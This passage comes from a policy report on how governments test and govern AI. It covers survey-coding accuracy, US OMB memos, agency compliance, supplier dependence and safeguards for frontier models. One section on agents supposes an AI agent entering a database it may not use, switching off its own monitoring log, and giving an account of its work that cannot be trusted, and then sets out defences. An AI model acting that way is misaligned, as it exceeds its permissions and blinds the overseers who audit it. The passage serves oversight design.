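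The argument for relying on tested performance is still the better one for coding, because a wrong code affects a total and not a decision about the person who gave the answer. It would be much weaker for a benefit claim, because the claimant is owed reasons and good average accuracy doesn't provide them. But the argument holds only while testing continues, and the plan for Survey Assist doesn't include enough of it. ONS intends to drop clerical review once the tool is in use, because of the volume of answers, and rely on the fixed test set and on analysts who look for implausible totals before publication.

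ONS does not need to check every answer, which would be impossible. If staff coded a random 400 new answers each quarter, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of two percentage points, so a fall to 75% would probably show within two quarters. Langezaal and colleagues report that experienced coders handle about 2,700 job descriptions a month, so one of them could do the year's 1,600 checks in less than three weeks.

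## What do these cases teach governments about using frontier models?

Government offices now buy access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which private companies usually build and run. Staff use them to draft, search, summarise and write code. Some models also work as agents, carrying out a whole task in many steps without a person directing each one. These uses are harder to check than coding survey answers, where an office can compare 400 of its model's codes a quarter with the correct ones and learn how often the model is right. An office that gives everybody an assistant has no list of correct answers to compare against, and the rules that governments have written only partly make up for that.

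### The American memos

The main US rules are in three memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. The broadest, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), classifies uses of AI rather than models. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services.

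Agencies must test a high-impact use before launch, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal to a human. They must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process. Amsterdam made this comparison, but DWP did not. A colleague who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must stop any use that does not meet these requirements.

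OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including the detection of benefit fraud, and a use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. A US version of DWP's advances model would therefore be presumed high-impact and subject to stricter requirements. Officials can rebut the presumption in writing, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them.

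OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers AI purchases. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined itself. These data should resemble the real work as closely as possible, and the supplier should not have access to them. They serve the same purpose as the expert-coded sample, and keeping them from the supplier prevents it from tuning a model to the test. Contracts must also bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. OMB encourages agencies to require suppliers to restore the previous version of a model if a new one performs badly.

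OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers large language models that agencies buy. It implements a presidential order that these models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad answers. OMB advises them to avoid demanding the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

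Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. All four items on the minimum list do come from the supplier, but M-25-22 separately requires contracts to let agencies run their own tests.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other agencies, has added a standard clause for language models. Industry objected strongly to the March 2026 draft. The June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final rules were due to take effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026).

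None of the three OMB memos binds national security systems. In a June 2026 memo, the president told national security agencies to move faster on AI and work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact uses or stop those uses. The table draws on FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies.

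| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 high-impact uses and took four others out of service |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and reported no non-compliant ones |
| NASA | Had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact use and gave no appeal process for the other two |
| Energy | Moved two uses out of the high-impact category |
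| Environmental Protection Agency | Moved one use out of the category and had not met all requirements for another |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Had not published an updated inventory |

The two uses that the Department of Energy reclassified were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The new label may be right, because an assistant that tidies up emails is rarely the basis for a decision about anyone. But the same assistant can also summarise a job applicant's file, so a single label for the whole product is of limited use.

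The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, took a similar position in August, advising that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the strict category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet OMB presumes that pre-employment screening belongs in that category. The EU court's SCHUFA ruling suggests a better test, which is how strongly people rely on the output in practice. An agency can know that only if it measures how often staff depart from the AI's advice.

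### Britain and Australia

The UK government's main document on using AI is its *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025. Its ten principles, such as keeping meaningful human control at the right stages, are guidance and are not binding. The binding duties come mainly from data protection law and the compulsory register of algorithms.

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's policy on government use of AI has been in force since September 2024. Agencies must name accountable officials and publish a statement on how they use AI, and a December 2025 revision added impact assessments and internal registers of uses. The practice auditors describe falls short of the policy. The national audit office (ANAO) still refers in its 2026–27 plans to weaknesses in how the tax office designs, deploys and monitors AI models.

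### Which habits carry over?

The easiest habit for governments to copy from statisticians is judging a model separately on each task. The Census Bureau's language model coded survey answers far better than it coded tax forms. But people can use a general assistant for any task they think of, and managers may not know what those tasks are.

Governments could find out how their staff use frontier models by sampling requests. Suppose an office reads a random 400 of last month's requests and finds that 20 were for a summary of a claimant's file. It would know that about 5% of requests, give or take two points, are for these summaries, and that it needs to test how well the model writes them.

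Checking a random sample of outputs works well for mistakes that are fairly common and do little harm, but badly for rare, serious ones. Suppose an assistant puts one person's medical details in a letter to somebody else once in every 10,000 letters. An office that checked 400 random letters would miss the problem 96% of the time, and it would have to check about 30,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case. After 400 clean letters, it could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.75%, which at 50,000 letters a year would still allow up to 375 such mistakes annually.

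A statistical agency can tolerate rare errors because they barely change a total, but a single faulty letter can send someone's medical details to a stranger. An office that sends letters therefore also needs to check every one for specific faults, for example with software that compares the name on the letter with the name on the file.

Many outputs also have no correct version to compare them with. Two experts coding the same workplace injury agreed only 70.4% of the time, even with a detailed classification, and two managers grading a draft letter would have less guidance. The managers could still agree on narrower questions, such as whether the letter states the right amount and deadline.

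Setting a stopping rule before a pilot is harder for governments than it sounds. Amsterdam's model had to outperform caseworkers and did not, while DWP had not named any result that would make it switch its model off. OMB requires agencies to plan for stopping high-impact AI that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but lets each agency decide what that level is. An agency should write down the minimum score it will accept before it sees any results, because people with a stake in a project will be tempted to accept almost any result.

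The exemption for pilots weakens the rule further. Amsterdam's pilot screened every new applicant for three months, and the IRS replaced its old method of choosing research audits while officials still called the new one a pilot. An agency can therefore use a model on real cases when it knows least about the model, although OMB asks for the usual safeguards where practicable. A stopping rule for a frontier model also has to apply to each new version, because an assistant that passed its test in March may be running on a different model by September.

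The IRS also dropped the old method before it had finished documenting the new one. With a frontier model, the supplier holds much of what an office would want to document, including details of the training data. The office controls its own prompts, settings and outputs, but federal record-keeping rules do not require it to keep all of them.

Using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. A prompt or an answer may become one if, for example, the agency relies on it in a decision. Even then, staff may be able to treat it as an intermediate record and destroy it once the next version exists. Early deletion is sensible for notes of a routine meeting, but an office investigating why a model misread 500 claims would need the deleted prompts and answers. The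 office should therefore set a longer retention period for any use it intends to test.

All these checks need staff who can judge a model. IRS officials told GAO that they planned to use more AI, but they had not identified the skills they would need or planned how to fill the gaps. Skilled staff can choose hard test cases, notice when a new version answers differently and recognise a poor explanation from the supplier, even though they cannot look inside the supplier's model. The OECD warned in 2025 that governments can weaken their own capacity if they rely too heavily on buying AI instead of building some of it.

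### When the model acts on its own

An AI agent can cause trouble outside the organization that uses it. For example, a company might tell its agent to gather information for a client, and the agent might get into a government database it has no permission to use.

Rules about which AI an agency may adopt offer little protection here, because an agent can reach a government system even if its operator has no contract to work on it. Governments could at least require prompt notice, because officials cannot investigate a breach or warn anyone until they know about it. The GDPR generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, and governments could set a similar deadline for incidents involving AI agents.

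An agent might also interfere with its own monitoring, for instance by switching off a log that slows its work. That would especially undermine random checks, because a random sample of the log represents the agent's work only if the log is complete.

An office should store the log on a system that the agent cannot alter, and draw the sample only after the work is finished. It should not accept the agent's own account of its work as evidence.

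Agents also take many steps, and small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 50-step task correctly only 61% of the time. Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, so the office cannot work out how often whole tasks succeed by testing single steps. It has to check finished tasks, and each takes a person much longer to check than an occupation code.

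An office can set a percentage of wrong codes at which it stops using a model, but one case of unauthorised access should be enough to suspend an agent. An office can also limit the damage beforehand by giving the agent only the records its task requires, and by requiring a person's approval for steps that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting a file. The International Monetary Fund's StatGPT is a strict example, because its language model can only write database queries. An office could also extend an agent's permissions gradually, as BLS did when it extended its autocoder one code at a time.

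### Public methods, private models

Statistical agencies did not depend on a supplier for the methods they adopted in the twentieth century. Neyman and Hansen published their methods, so any office could check the mathematics and train its own staff. A handful of companies now develop the most capable AI models, and they keep most of the weights and training data secret.

The contract determines much of what an agency can find out about a model. Agencies often buy through a reseller, and OMB acknowledges that what they can then learn depends on whether the model's developer will cooperate. Under OMB memo M-25-22, contracts must not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the supplier tests its model or what the tests found. That wording does not guarantee a right to publish the results. Statistical agencies have to explain their methods to the public, so they should negotiate that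 right before signing.

### A supplier removed in 180 days

A dispute in the United States shows how quickly a government's own decision can cut its agencies off from a supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), ordered staff to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused because it wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An order to stop using Anthropic's technology went to all federal agencies, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of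 Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

Courts have disagreed about the dispute. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a separate case under a different law. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorised. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

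The dispute was about control of the model and the terms of its use, so an office would have had to replace Claude even if its work with the model had passed every accuracy test. Half a year is short for such a change, given that Statistics Canada and the IRS each ran an old and a new method side by side for a year. An office that publishes monthly would have had about six production cycles to choose a substitute, rewrite its prompts and test them. Any break in its series would have fallen in the middle of the year.

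The case is a strong argument for keeping the old method usable. BLS could send cases back to human coders in 2023 because it still employed them. Keeping that option costs money, but coding the random check sample also keeps staff in practice. Some uses of frontier models, such as answering the public's questions at night in 20 languages, have no old method, so the fallback is a reduced service or a second supplier.

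OMB tells agencies to include contract terms that make it easier to move data and models between suppliers, but a prompt may not work as well on another company's model. At Insee, changing only the list of possible codes in the prompt changed a single model's accuracy by ten points. An office should therefore test a second supplier's model on the same hidden data before it needs to switch.

### Europe's shared tools

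European statistical offices are trying to reduce their dependence by working together. The 16-country project AIML4OS is building a common platform with tested tools, guidance and places to experiment safely. Its subjects include coding, satellite images, language models and synthetic data. Another shared service, the Web Intelligence Hub, collects and processes website content for official statistics, so each office does not have to build its own software.

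Many statistical offices once depended on expensive commercial software and have gradually moved to R and Python, free programming languages that anyone can inspect. This precedent is encouraging, but volunteers can write a statistics package, while training a frontier model takes far more computing power than any statistical office has. Even the open models that Insee runs on its own platform come from technology companies, Qwen from Alibaba and Gemma from Google.

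Shared infrastructure is also a solution for countries that can pay for it. In the Zambian trial, a hosted commercial model coded 1,000 records for about $1 and did better than the interviewers. An office with few servers and data scientists may reasonably choose to depend on such a model if it keeps its own expert-coded records to test the next one.

### Test everything, move fast or rely on the law?

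The best argument for testing every use as statisticians do is what offices have learned by measuring. BLS, for example, needed an expert-coded sample to learn how often its manual process chose the wrong occupation. Testing can also take less work than it seems. If each of the 90 high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs needed 1,600 checks a year, the 144,000 checks would take one person about 53 months at the speed of experienced occupation coders, or four to five people a year. The actual workload would be much higher, because some of these uses help to review colonoscopies, and a doctor needs longer to check a colonoscopy than a coder needs to check a job title.

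People who want to set controls by risk and otherwise move fast argue that delay also does harm. The White House (2025) blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The BLS figures support the argument about delay. The neural network assigned the right occupation code 10.3 percentage points more often than the manual process did, so each year in which people alone coded 300,000 cases would have produced about 31,000 more wrong occupation codes.

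The weakness of this position is that the agency that wants a tool also decides whether the strict rules apply to it. OMB requires a public summary of each decision to remove a presumed high-impact use from that category, but no independent party has to agree. Moving quickly may also reduce public trust. The Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments, inventories and ways to seek redress do much to build trust in government AI.

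Supporters of relying on existing law can point out that the worst cases ended without the need for a rule about AI. Dutch judges used a human rights convention signed in 1950 to stop SyRI, and Robodebt failed because it broke ordinary social security law. General legal duties also tend to last, whereas M-26-04 has an expiry date and the EU postponed its high-risk rules for benefits before they applied.

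Courts usually act after the harm is done. By the time the Australian government gave up its defence of Robodebt, it had unlawfully claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people. Dumpert argues that existing rules are enough for German statistics, but the argument excludes generative AI that drafts and summarises text, which many offices now buy. General principles also need tools that turn them into procedures, which *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls "intermediate instruments". Germany's quality guidelines for machine learning are one example.

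Where answers can be checked, the statisticians' approach is the best of the three, because checking a few hundred takes little work and shows whether the office is meeting its legal duty to be accurate. Sorting by risk is reasonable for drafting and searching, as long as someone outside the office that runs the tool approves the risk label and a random sample of real requests confirms it. For agents, limits on access have to come before either approach, since a random check would usually find a rare breach too late.
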